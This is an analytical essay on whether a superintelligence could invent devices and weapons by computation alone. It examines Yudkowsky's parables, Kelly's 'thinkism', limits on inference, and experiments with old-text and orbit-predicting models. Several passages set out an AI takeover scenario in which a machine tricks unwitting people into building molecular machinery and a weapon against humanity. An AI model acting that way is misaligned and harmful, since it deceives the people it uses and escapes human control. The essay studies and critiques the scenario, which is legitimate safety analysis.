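# Whether a superintelligence could invent new weapons by simulation instead of experiment

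## What is claimed, and what would have to be true?

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence hold that a machine far more intelligent than any person could invent new technology, including weapons, almost entirely by thinking. It would start from known physics and the published scientific literature, calculate how a new device would behave, and produce a design that works the first time anyone builds it. Other writers argue that no inventor could skip the laboratory, because simulating matter takes too much computation and too many details of the world are unrecorded. The dispute matters because experiments take time, need equipment and staff, and can attract notice, so an inventor who didn't need them could work faster and more quietly.

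### The terms

A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans at every kind of thinking. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes Good in *Superintelligent*, a reference entry for AI researchers, and adds that such a system would still obey physical law, run on finite hardware and sometimes be wrong. It might, for instance, be unable to state exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, although no human could say in advance whether its estimate was too high or too low. An estimate used in weapon design could likewise be the best anyone could make and still be too rough to build from.

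*Simulation* means using a model to compute what a physical system will do, without building the system. Most engineering simulations include measured values, such as the strength of a steel or the drag on a wing. A *first-principles prediction* uses only basic physical laws, with no fitting to measurements of the system in question.

An *experiment* is any new observation made to learn how the world behaves. It may be a single laboratory measurement or a *full test*, which is a trial of the complete device in realistic conditions. A machine that reads published measurements is not experimenting, because other people already made those observations.

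Finally, *first-attempt success* means that a new design works the first time it is built, with no earlier prototype or full test. Such a success can still come after many experiments. For example, a team can spend years testing valves and circuits on a bench and then launch a spacecraft that works on its only flight.

### How the claim developed

An early source is Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which popularised nanotechnology, the building of devices with control over individual molecules. Drexler argued that engineers who understand the relevant physics can design devices before the means to manufacture them exist.

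Drexler's later *Nanosystems* (1992) worked out many such designs. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that Drexler often chose them because they were easy to analyse. For example, he considered computers made of moving diamond rods because their behaviour was easier to calculate in 1992 than that of electronic computers. Robert Freitas took the same approach in 1998 with a paper design for an artificial red blood cell. He calculated that its diamond or corundum shell would withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but designed it to hold only 1,000.

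Margins like that are a serious way to handle uncertainty. If a calculation may be wrong by a factor of ten, a designer can choose a design that would work anyway. But a margin covers only the quantities the designer thought to calculate. Nobody has built Freitas's cell, and even according to the supplement, a first idea for a very novel, complex design is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere".

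The same supplement cites as encouraging a 1959 estimate by the physicist Richard Feynman that all the books ever written would fit into a speck of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide, at 100 atoms per bit. Memory cards have since come within about a factor of 1,000 of that density. Feynman's forecast was remarkable, but it covered only what physics permits, and the semiconductor industry needed decades of trial and error to get from there to working designs.

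Drexler had human engineers in mind. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, imagined a much greater mind doing the work. His parable *That Alien Message* (2008) describes a world of unusually clever people who receive a slow coded signal from the stars. In the first two decades they receive three pictures of a few million bits each, and from these they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell far short of using his evidence efficiently, and adds that an ideal reasoner would think of general relativity within three video frames of a falling apple.

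The end of the story bears more directly on invention. The humans turn out to be living in a simulation run by slower and duller aliens. They read a handful of the aliens' physics papers, do their engineering in a simulation of the aliens' physics, and trick an alien into assembling the result, which works. The story assumes a lot in the humans' favor. The aliens had already done the experiments reported in the papers, and the whole episode takes three alien days but half a billion human years, a speed advantage of about 60 billion to one. According to the later supplement, a superintelligence on existing hardware would think at least 10,000 times faster than people, a figure six million times smaller. The parable shows what its author believes intelligence could do with almost unlimited time to think, but not how much time a real machine would have.

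Yudkowsky described a real-world version of the scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In this version, a superintelligence with internet access designs molecular machinery by calculation and gets unwitting people to make the first parts. Those parts build more capable machines, which eventually produce a weapon against which humanity has no defence.

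Yudkowsky calls this scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and might find something better. This makes it hard to argue against, since a critic who finds an unworkable step has not shown that every other route fails. But the scenario is a lower bound only if its steps would work. If nobody can say whether they would work without trials, it is a conjecture about what a superintelligence could do.

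*AGI Ruin* cites as evidence AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. The result shows that a machine need not stop at the human level. But AlphaZero could practise in a perfect simulation, because the rules of Go are complete and take very little computation to run. Nobody has such a simulation of a living cell or a chemical plant.

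The other is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve that problem without planet-sized computers, and Yudkowsky notes that they ask this less often now. He is right that they overestimated the computing power required. But AlphaFold 2 learned from many thousands of protein structures that biologists had already measured, rather than working from first principles, so its success is evidence that AI can get more out of old experiments.

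By 2025 the claim had become more guarded. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares, the institute's president, argue that superhuman AI would end in human extinction. In their supplement, they write that molecular engineering of this kind looks "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and that the testing phase need not be very long, which implies that some testing would still be needed. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, grants that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results, but argues that better thinking can replace many experiments. The book's main argument does not depend on this point. Its takeover story does not assume that the AI can build things atom by atom, so someone could reject the nanotechnology scenario and still accept the book's conclusion.

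### "Thinkism" and the cost of computing

The opposing side's best-known term, "thinkism", predates *AGI Ruin*. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on the blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly quoted an early version of the scenario from the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called. In that version, a new AI goes from gathering computing power to working nanotechnology within days. Kelly thought the story confused intelligence with work. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter restatement, defines thinkism as the fallacy "that problems can be solved by greater intelligence alone".

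Kelly has two main arguments. The first is that the data do not exist yet. No amount of reading and thinking will reveal how cells age, because nobody has made the necessary observations, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The second is that experiments take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, so an experiment on ageing takes months or years. A computer model of the cell can run faster, but someone has to check it against real cells, which is also slow.

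The argument about time is hard to dispute where it applies. The argument about data is weaker than Kelly suggests. He asserts that no intelligence could extract the answer from existing literature, but he gives no way to tell how much that literature already contains. His examples also come mostly from fields where basic knowledge was missing, whereas a device made of ordinary atoms needs no new particle physics. Nuclear fusion is his most relevant example, because physicists know the underlying laws very well but have struggled for decades to build a working power plant.

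An objection from computational physics fits the fusion case better. Even a machine that knew everything in the physics textbooks would still need enough computing power to do the calculations. The equations for electrons in a solid are well known, but the work of solving them exactly grows so quickly with the number of electrons that no conceivable computer could do it for most useful materials. Physicists therefore use approximations, which can be wrong by amounts that are hard to predict. A superintelligence might find better approximations, but how much better they could be depends partly on mathematical facts that intelligence cannot change.

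### Four requirements

For a superintelligence to invent a working device by simulation alone, four things would have to be true:

1. It knows the physical laws that govern the device.
2. It can compute the consequences of those laws in the time available.
3. It knows the particular materials and surroundings involved.
4. The first object built to its design works.

Published science already contains most of the physical laws the system would need. Quantum mechanics and electromagnetism govern the behaviour of ordinary atoms, and both are in any university library. The large open questions of fundamental physics, such as the nature of dark matter, have no known bearing on a machine the size of a cell or a truck. The published record lacks a complete set of higher-level rules, such as how a cell will respond to an unfamiliar molecule. Those rules presumably follow from the basic laws, but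 they would have to be computed. The long-running argument about how much physics one could infer from a falling apple therefore has little practical importance for a system that can read the published laws. It matters more as evidence about how much intelligence can infer from scarce data in general.

Computing power can be insufficient even where the laws are certain, as with electrons in solids. A simulation can also fail for lack of facts about the particular object, even when the laws and the computing power are adequate. Pure silicon, for example, conducts electricity very poorly at room temperature, but replacing one atom in a million with phosphorus makes it conduct roughly a million times better. An engineer can't work out from theory how much phosphorus a given piece contains, so the engineer or the supplier has to measure it. Even a good measurement may not be enough to predict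 a chaotic system, because tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from AI Impacts, uses this to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling on performance, however intelligent the system attempting them.

The first build can also go wrong when everything else is in order. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, even though the physics was not in doubt, because one piece of software reported thruster data in pound-force seconds and another expected newton-seconds. A more careful mind would probably have caught the mistake, so greater intelligence ought to reduce failures of this kind. It would do less to prevent a contaminated ingredient or a worker misreading an instruction, and those risks are present in the *AGI Ruin* scenario, where strangers make the first parts.

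Falling short on one requirement does not necessarily rule out success. A designer who cannot compute a quantity precisely, or does not know exactly what is in the material, may choose a design that tolerates the error. Freitas's hundredfold margin served this purpose. A first build can therefore work with an imperfect simulation, but only if the design can tolerate the remaining errors and the model omits no important effect.

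### Three versions of the claim

People who argue about this often use the same description for different claims. The strong claim is that a superintelligence could go from the published record to a working device without any new experiments. The moderate claim is that it might need a few experiments, perhaps a short round of measurements and one or two corrections. The weak claim is that it would need far fewer experiments than human inventors, though the number is left unspecified.

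The strong version is false for any device that requires even one experiment. The weak version is much harder to refute, because a critic would have to show that the number of trials needed depends on nature and hardly at all on skill. Few critics believe that. Kelly expects a superhuman AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some testing would be necessary. The remaining disagreement is about how many experiments would be needed, of what kind, and how long they would take.

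The answer also depends on how new the device is. Civil engineers already build standard road bridges successfully without a prototype. They come close to the moderate version of the claim with only human intelligence, because they have learned from thousands of earlier bridges what can go wrong. They still drill into the riverbank before building, because they can't learn from a textbook what lies under that particular bank.

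## How much physics could be inferred from a few observations?

Albert Einstein took about eight years to work out general relativity, the theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would think of it within three webcam frames, which would mean that intelligence can draw a great deal from very little evidence. Whether the claim is plausible depends on how much even a perfect reasoner could infer from those frames.

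### The evidence in the story

In *That Alien Message*, clever people watch stars brighten or dim one at a time, once a second. Each change gives them one *bit*, a single yes-or-no signal. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. Researchers notice that the sequence nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, so they lay it out as a picture of 512 by 256 cells, with 32 bits in each cell.

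Two theories survive the next few years. One holds that the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other that it comes from a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. The researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well their models predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit what everyone has already seen. A second picture arrives ten years later and rules out the leading automaton theories. The third shows for the first time how the objects accelerate, which forces a major revision of the surviving theory. Later pictures look much as expected.

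Even in the story, a civilisation full of Einsteins got the physics partly wrong after two pictures and needed more data to correct it. As some readers objected in the comments, the civilisation also started with a universe of its own to study and all the science it had built up there. Yudkowsky's answer, in the story itself, is that mathematicians would have invented projections and calculus without ever seeing an example. That may be true, but somebody would still have to find out which mathematics applies.

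### What one bit can do

Yudkowsky's argument relies on *Bayesian updating*, the standard rule for changing beliefs in response to evidence. A reasoner gives each hypothesis a starting probability. After each observation, the reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose a reasoner knows that someone let go of an apple at the first frame and that it had moved half a centimetre by the second. The reasoner considers two hypotheses equally likely: the apple moves at a steady speed and should cover another half centimetre by the third frame, or it accelerates steadily from rest and should cover another 1.5 centimetres. The third frame shows the larger distance, which had a 1 in 1,000 chance under the first hypothesis (perhaps through a camera glitch) and a 9 in 10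 chance under the second. The probability of steady speed drops from one half to about 1 in 900.

A single bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the probability a reasoner has assigned to its hypotheses. Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of *p* predict a 1, and the rest predict a 0. The reasoner expects a 1 with probability *p*, which would eliminate the remaining 1 − *p*, and a 0 with probability 1 − *p*, which would eliminate *p*. The expected amount eliminated is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. A bit can eliminate 99% of the probability, but only if the reasoner gave it a 1% chance of appearing.

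Yudkowsky is right that this limit leaves a lot of room. With ideal evidence, 500 bits would be enough to pick out one theory from about 10¹⁵⁰ equally likely ones. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), he loosely guesses that the true laws of physics would take 500 bits to describe. An uncompressed high-definition video frame contains about 50 million bits, a hundred thousand times as many.

But not all the bits in a file are evidence about gravity. Yudkowsky himself also notes that a redundant message conveys no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Most of the bits in a picture of an apple describe the apple's blemishes, the lighting and electrical noise in the camera.

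### The ideal reasoner that nobody can build

Bayesian updating needs a set of hypotheses and a starting probability for each. *Solomonoff induction*, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, supplies both. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the data were produced. A program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is a precise version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. The method discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, then predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

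Solomonoff proved that, for any source a computer could imitate, the method's total expected error stays below a limit set by the length of the shortest program for that source. The preference for short programs may also suit the real world. In a talk on the University of Oxford's *Kolmogorov complexity* podcast page, the physicist Ard Louis argues that many natural processes may be strongly biased towards simple outputs.

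No computer, however large, can run the method. There are infinitely many programs, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. A computer therefore can't work out exactly which programs belong in the vote. It could only approximate the method, for example by trying short programs for a limited time.

Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction as an upper limit on what can be inferred from data, and says that the civilisation in his story comes nowhere near it. He would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to using its sensory data efficiently. The limit therefore cannot show what a real system would infer from three frames, but it does show that the inability of human scientists to do it is a poor argument that nothing could.

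*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes what data imply from what anyone can compute from them. For example, an encrypted message may completely determine its contents and still be unreadable in practice. The essay also says that finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Trying every route would take that long, but mathematicians have used better methods to find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. Computation does have limits, but those of one method may not apply to a better one.

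### Three frames of an apple

Even with unlimited computing power, a reasoner can use only what the camera recorded. At 30 frames a second, the first and third frames are one fifteenth of a second apart. An apple released at the first frame falls about 2.2 centimetres by the third (½ × 9.81 m/s² × (1/15 s)²).

Newton's theory and Einstein's predict almost exactly the same motion for a falling object. At the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction is of the order of *GM*/*rc*², or 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *r* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. Over a fall of 2.2 centimetres, the two theories differ by about 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the radius of a hydrogen atom. If the picture is 1,080 pixels high and shows a scene one metre high, each pixel covers about a millimetre, which is tens of millions of times larger than the difference.

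The correction makes the apple accelerate very slightly faster, but a very slightly heavier Earth would do the same. A reasoner who doesn't know the Earth's mass from some other source cannot tell the two apart, even with a better camera.

The three frames don't establish that the acceleration is constant. The reasoner in the earlier example had the apple's release time, but a machine that has seen nothing else would not have it, and without it some constant acceleration fits any three heights. A fourth frame would provide the first check. The three frames do give one estimate of the acceleration, in pixels per frame squared. If the machine could locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel, that estimate would be accurate to about 2%, which amounts to only five or six bits of information.

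Many other theories fit the frames just as well. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal lists several in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might exert a constant force on everything above it, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Even if masses do attract each other, the frames do not show how the force changes with distance. Over a fall of 2.2 centimetres, an inverse-square force from the Earth's centre grows by 7 parts in a billion and an inverse-cube force by 10.

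One reader replied that an inverse-square law is the natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly thins out over the surface of a growing sphere. titotal agreed that the idea deserved consideration, but pointed out that nothing in three frames shows the force varying with distance. Newton's theory also requires an unseen object some 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, millions of metres away. Any reasoner might suspect that the world continues beyond the picture, but the frames give little reason to prefer Newton's theory to a simple downward force.

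### Isolating one force from the others

Two apples in the same video fall side by side and show no sign of attracting each other. Taken alone, that looks like evidence against universal gravitation. The attraction exists, but it is extremely weak, and titotal calculates how weak for two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart. Some of the figures in the post are wrong:

| Quantity | titotal | Recomputed |
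|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they meet | 5 days | about 30 hours |
| Mercury's anomaly, per century | 38 arcseconds | 43 arcseconds |

The first error seems to come from using the force in newtons as the acceleration, without dividing by the apple's mass, and it causes the next two errors. The post's figure for the force is roughly right. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two neighbouring apples also disturb the air between them in a way that could look like a weak attraction.

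Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798 by shutting out nearly every other influence on his apparatus. He hung two small lead balls from the ends of a light rod on a thin wire, enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts, and placed lead balls of about 160 kilograms near the small ones. The force on each small ball was about one fifty-millionth of its weight, enough to move the ends of the rod by a few millimetres. (titotal gives the rotation as 50 millionths of a degree, apparently mistaking the ratio of forces for an angle; it was about a quarter of a degree.) titotal points out that nobody would carry out such an experiment by accident.

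The last row of the table concerns the observation that first favoured Einstein over Newton. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's theory does not explain 43 arcseconds of this turning per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), even after astronomers allow for the pull of the other planets. The figure of 38 was the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's original estimate, from 1859. Astronomers needed many decades of telescope records to detect the anomaly, and webcam footage of an apple does not contain that information.

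titotal concludes from examples like these that an AI could deduce the laws far faster than people did, but not without the actual experiments. The claim about speed is plausible, but the examples don't establish that experiments are necessary. Newton supported his inverse-square law with observations of the Moon and planets, which move at many different distances and didn't have to be isolated because they were already in a near-vacuum. A few months of video of Jupiter's moons would teach a good reasoner far more about gravity than video of any number of falling apples. titotal has shown that these particular frames lack the information, but not how much well-chosen passive observation could reveal.

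The post also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both came from computer graphics projects whose code contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that cannot rule out that a scene is simulated has to consider any law a programmer might have written, and a programmer has no reason to include curved space just to make an apple fall. Some readers answered that even a drawn apple is evidence of a world in which someone drew it. That is a fair point, and it could give the machine a reason to keep considering richer theories of the outside world, but the picture still isn't a measurement of gravity.

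### Is Newton's theory simpler than Einstein's?

When two theories fit the frames equally well, a Solomonoff reasoner compares only their lengths. titotal argues that Newton's law easily beats general relativity, since it takes fewer symbols and much less computation, and that a constant downward force beats both.

One reader replied that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. A law can be short to state but hard to compute, and Solomonoff induction penalises only length. Einstein's field equations fit on one line if the geometry of curved spaces is already defined. They seem long partly because people take flat space for granted and think only curved space needs to be specified. In a 2025 exchange on the newsletter Understanding AI, a commenter added that Newton's theory is stranger than Einstein's because it has gravity act instantly across any distance.

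titotal partly gave way. For someone who knew what Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant, general relativity could reasonably count as the simpler theory. But three pictures of an apple contain none of that. Several readers thought that they might contain some of it, since light on a wet apple bends and splits into colours, and a theory of light could lead to relativity. A webcam, however, records only three brightness values at each point, for red, green and blue. That is too little to reconstruct a spectrum.

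Both sides also have to account for what one reader called "bridge rules", which connect the laws of physics to the pixels. To reproduce the frames, a program must specify that there is a camera, that it is on a planet of a certain size, that the planet has apples, and so on. These rules probably take far more bits than the laws. Because the method penalises all bits equally, it would accept slightly longer laws in return for much shorter bridge rules. The reader expected most of the probability to go to theories with more complicated laws than Newton's and simpler bridge rules. Another reader thought the bridge rules might fit into a megabyte, in which case a few frames could contain enough data to justify including them. Nobody in the discussion calculated the length of the laws or the bridge rules.

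The disagreement matters because small differences in program length have large effects on probability. If the shortest program using general relativity is 10 bits longer than its Newtonian rival, it gets about a thousandth of the rival's probability, and it's fair to say the reasoner is considering it. If it is 100 bits longer, the ratio is about 10⁻³⁰. The 90-bit difference between these cases is only about eleven characters of ordinary text, and the choice of programming language alone could produce it. That choice could decide the answer when the reasoner has only three frames, though it stops mattering with unlimited data.

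Yudkowsky's claim is partly defensible because he wrote only that general relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps behind Newtonian mechanics. A machine that had explored all of mathematics might well already have the equations, and three frames would not refute them. titotal considers this reading but sets it aside because what matters is whether the machine could use the knowledge to achieve anything. That is the right test for an inventor, since nobody can design a reliable device around one theory out of millions that have not yet failed. The reader who argued most carefully for the simplicity of general relativity declined to defend the three-frame claim.

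### A reasoner with a library

A real system would read the scientific literature rather than start from three frames, as readers of the original story pointed out in 2008 and titotal accepts. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is a contradiction in terms. On this view, intelligence consists largely of stored patterns that a system reuses on new problems, and the system must either learn them from data or get them from a designer who did. Every capable AI system so far has learned from enormous amounts of data, though the argument doesn't prove that a superintelligence without prior knowledge is impossible.

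Einstein's work is a better guide than the webcam example to what a reasoner can do with published results. He found general relativity without running experiments, by looking for a theory that would explain existing results, including precise measurements showing that bodies of different materials fall at the same rate. In November 1915 he used his new equations to calculate the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit, without adjusting anything to fit. Astronomers had published the anomaly more than fifty years earlier, and a better reasoner might have explained it sooner. It is hard to estimate how many other discoveries could be made from the existing literature, and results from actual AI systems are better evidence on that than thought experiments.

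Some of the remaining ambiguity would not matter to an engineer. Raye observes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that any finite body of evidence fits several incompatible theories, such as the rival interpretations of quantum mechanics. These interpretations describe very different worlds but make the same predictions, so a transistor designed under one will work under the others. It matters more whether the apple is on a planet or in an accelerating spaceship, because the next thing one builds would behave quite differently in each.

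## Have AI systems worked out physical laws from limited evidence?

One way to test what a machine could discover from the existing record is to train it only on writing from before a certain date, then see whether it arrives at what scientists found next. This is usually called the *Einstein test*, because people most often propose hiding general relativity.

### The rules of the test

In the most detailed version of the proposal, a committee of experts picks a past breakthrough and collects everything that was known before it. The system gets the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, worded to avoid hinting at the answer. It passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. It may also ask for experiments. The experts supply any data that scientists of the period had or could have obtained, and they must arrange any new experiment the system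 designs. Because the system can request experiments, a pass would show that a machine can do first-rate science, but not that it can do so without them.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, described a simpler test in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

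The choice of 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein had published his *equivalence principle*, which holds that nobody can tell gravity apart from acceleration within a small enough region. By 1911 he had used it to predict that gravity bends light. A machine with a complete library from that year would already have one of the main ideas, though it would still have to connect gravity with curved space and time and find the right equations.

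### Models trained on old books

Michael Hla trained a language model called GPT-1900 on text from before 1900, so it would have to discover both relativity and quantum theory for itself. It has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and is very weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested it on multiple-choice questions from school science in *A Language Model from 1913*. It scored 23.9% on the harder set, about what guessing among four answers would give. It could correctly describe and date only 5.6% of a list of historical events from before its cutoff. If such a model wrote a sentence that sounded like relativity, it would be hard to attribute the sentence to reasoning, and if it failed to, that would be little evidence about larger models.

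Talkie-1930 is about four times as large, with 13 billion parameters, and got 34.5% of the earlier events right. But its training text runs to the end of 1930, fifteen years after general relativity, so it can't be used for Hassabis's test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests testing it on later work instead, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or a 1935 helicopter patent.

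The reported test was in programming, which no text from 1930 describes. The model was given a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and 100 attempts at each new problem. All its correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model had apparently applied the idea that decoding reverses encoding, which is a real generalisation but a long way from a new theory of gravity. Scores rose slowly with the size of the model.

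Later knowledge also gets into the training text. Talkie could give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. When Luo and colleagues asked it about 1,025 events from after its cutoff, it showed some knowledge of 0.9% of them. Even at that low rate, a single paragraph about curved space could spoil an Einstein test. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, which has a 1913 cutoff, to library catalogues that date a periodical by the year it began, so much later volumes can get past the cutoff. The same error could affect scientific journals. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge doesn't reliably remove it.

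The historical training text also has gaps and errors. Both Talkie and the 1913 model learned almost entirely from English text, while Einstein published in German and took his geometry largely from German and Italian mathematicians. Scanning errors also reduce performance. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on raw scans achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Larger models trained on better text may overcome these problems, but the trials so far don't show whether a capable system would pass.

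### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

Simulated data avoid leaks, because the researchers decide everything the system sees. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

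They then checked whether the network had learned the law of gravity. They gave it a sample of the true forces on the planets, trained it further to predict the rest, and had a program search for the formula that best matched its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one set of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For four other sets, it found four other formulas, none of them sensible.

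The network may not have had enough information, because a light planet's path reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues addressed this by including two true forces from each solar system they tested, so that only the distance still varied. They also ran the same procedure on a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and that method recovered Newton's law for all five sets.

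In a smaller trial, the researchers gave three commercial language models a planet's positions at 450 moments and ten of the true forces, then asked for the missing values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the models' training data. The trial covered only five solar systems and the models date from 2025, but it suggests that a system can be trained on a law and still fail to recognize that it applies.

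For an inventor, this is more worrying than failing the Einstein test, because a new device is a new task. A network that has learned to predict familiar cases may make confident but nonsensical predictions when a designer uses it for something else.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It never learned this well, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

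The new network still did not learn forces when it was given 100 past positions. Like Kepler, it described orbits as ellipses without explaining them. Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When they gave it only the last two positions, the force became easier to read than the ellipse's dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999.

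So something Newtonian did appear, but the researchers had supplied much of it. They chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation of motion needs no more than that. With so short a history, the next position is roughly

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²,

and a network that predicts it accurately can hardly avoid computing something equivalent to the acceleration. Every simulated planet also circled the same sun, which left no masses to discover. The network did not write down a law, and Liu and colleagues point out that they found the forces because they knew to look for them. It also made worse long-range predictions than the ellipse-fitting version, so anyone selecting for accuracy alone would have thrown the more Newtonian network away.

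Machines have recovered the law of gravitation when given more help. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 that extracted it from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. More recent systems are also better at predicting than explaining. In *EurekaBench* (2026), AI agents ran series of experiments and proposed mechanisms for what they observed. They beat human scientists at prediction but fell well short of them in scientific insight.

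### "LLMs can't jump"

Language models may be unable to make this kind of discovery, as *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues from the history of general relativity. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. *Induction* finds patterns in data, *deduction* works out what follows from given premises, and *abduction* invents a new premise to explain something surprising.

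Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because there was almost no error to correct. Newton's theory fitted nearly every observation, and astronomers blamed the oddity in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction needs premises. Einstein got his premise by imagining a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of an object, the floor rushes up to meet it, exactly as if the object were falling under gravity. Einstein concluded that the two situations were physically the same. On Zahavy's account, this step relied on a bodily sense of what falling is like, and a system that has only processed text has nothing comparable.

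Zahavy concedes that a modern language model, given Einstein's premises, could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even catch the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to discard a nearly correct equation, which delayed them by two years. A test with a 1911 cutoff would therefore give the model part of what Zahavy thinks it can't produce.

The claim's intended scope is not entirely clear. In the abstract, Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the leap, but in the conclusion claims only that "current" ones could not have invented general relativity. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes adding a *world model*, a learned simulation in which a system can act and see what happens. So even if the whole argument is right, it applies only to systems that learn from text alone. It would not cover a superintelligence with a good physics simulator, which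 the claim about inventing weapons by simulation assumes.

The argument also has weak steps. Einstein had strong data to work from, since measurements accurate to about one part in a billion had shown that bodies of different materials fall at the same rate. Newton's theory treats this as a coincidence, so a program looking for the simplest explanation would have had a reason to look for a theory that explains it. Zahavy replies that the route to general relativity went through more complicated theories before reaching a simple one, and that such a program might settle for positing an unseen planet. These are good reasons to expect the search to be hard, but they don't show that it is structurally impossible.

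One scientist's route to a theory may not be the only one. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) gives the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 explained the light given off by hot bodies by supposing that energy comes in amounts proportional to frequency. He did not need to imagine any bodily sensation. Balani and Panda still think that present models lack something, because being wrong has no consequences for a model whose parameters are fixed while it runs. That objection would not apply to a system that kept learning.

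*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested a small part of the leap on fourteen models. It used problems with a standard answer, and versions of them with added conditions that ruled that answer out. On the main set, three commercial models gave the standard answer in 106 of 108 trials where it was correct, and found the right alternative in 159 of 162 where it wasn't. The models didn't have to think of the conditions themselves, as Einstein did, because the experimenters supplied them.

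### Why a proof is easier to trust than a material

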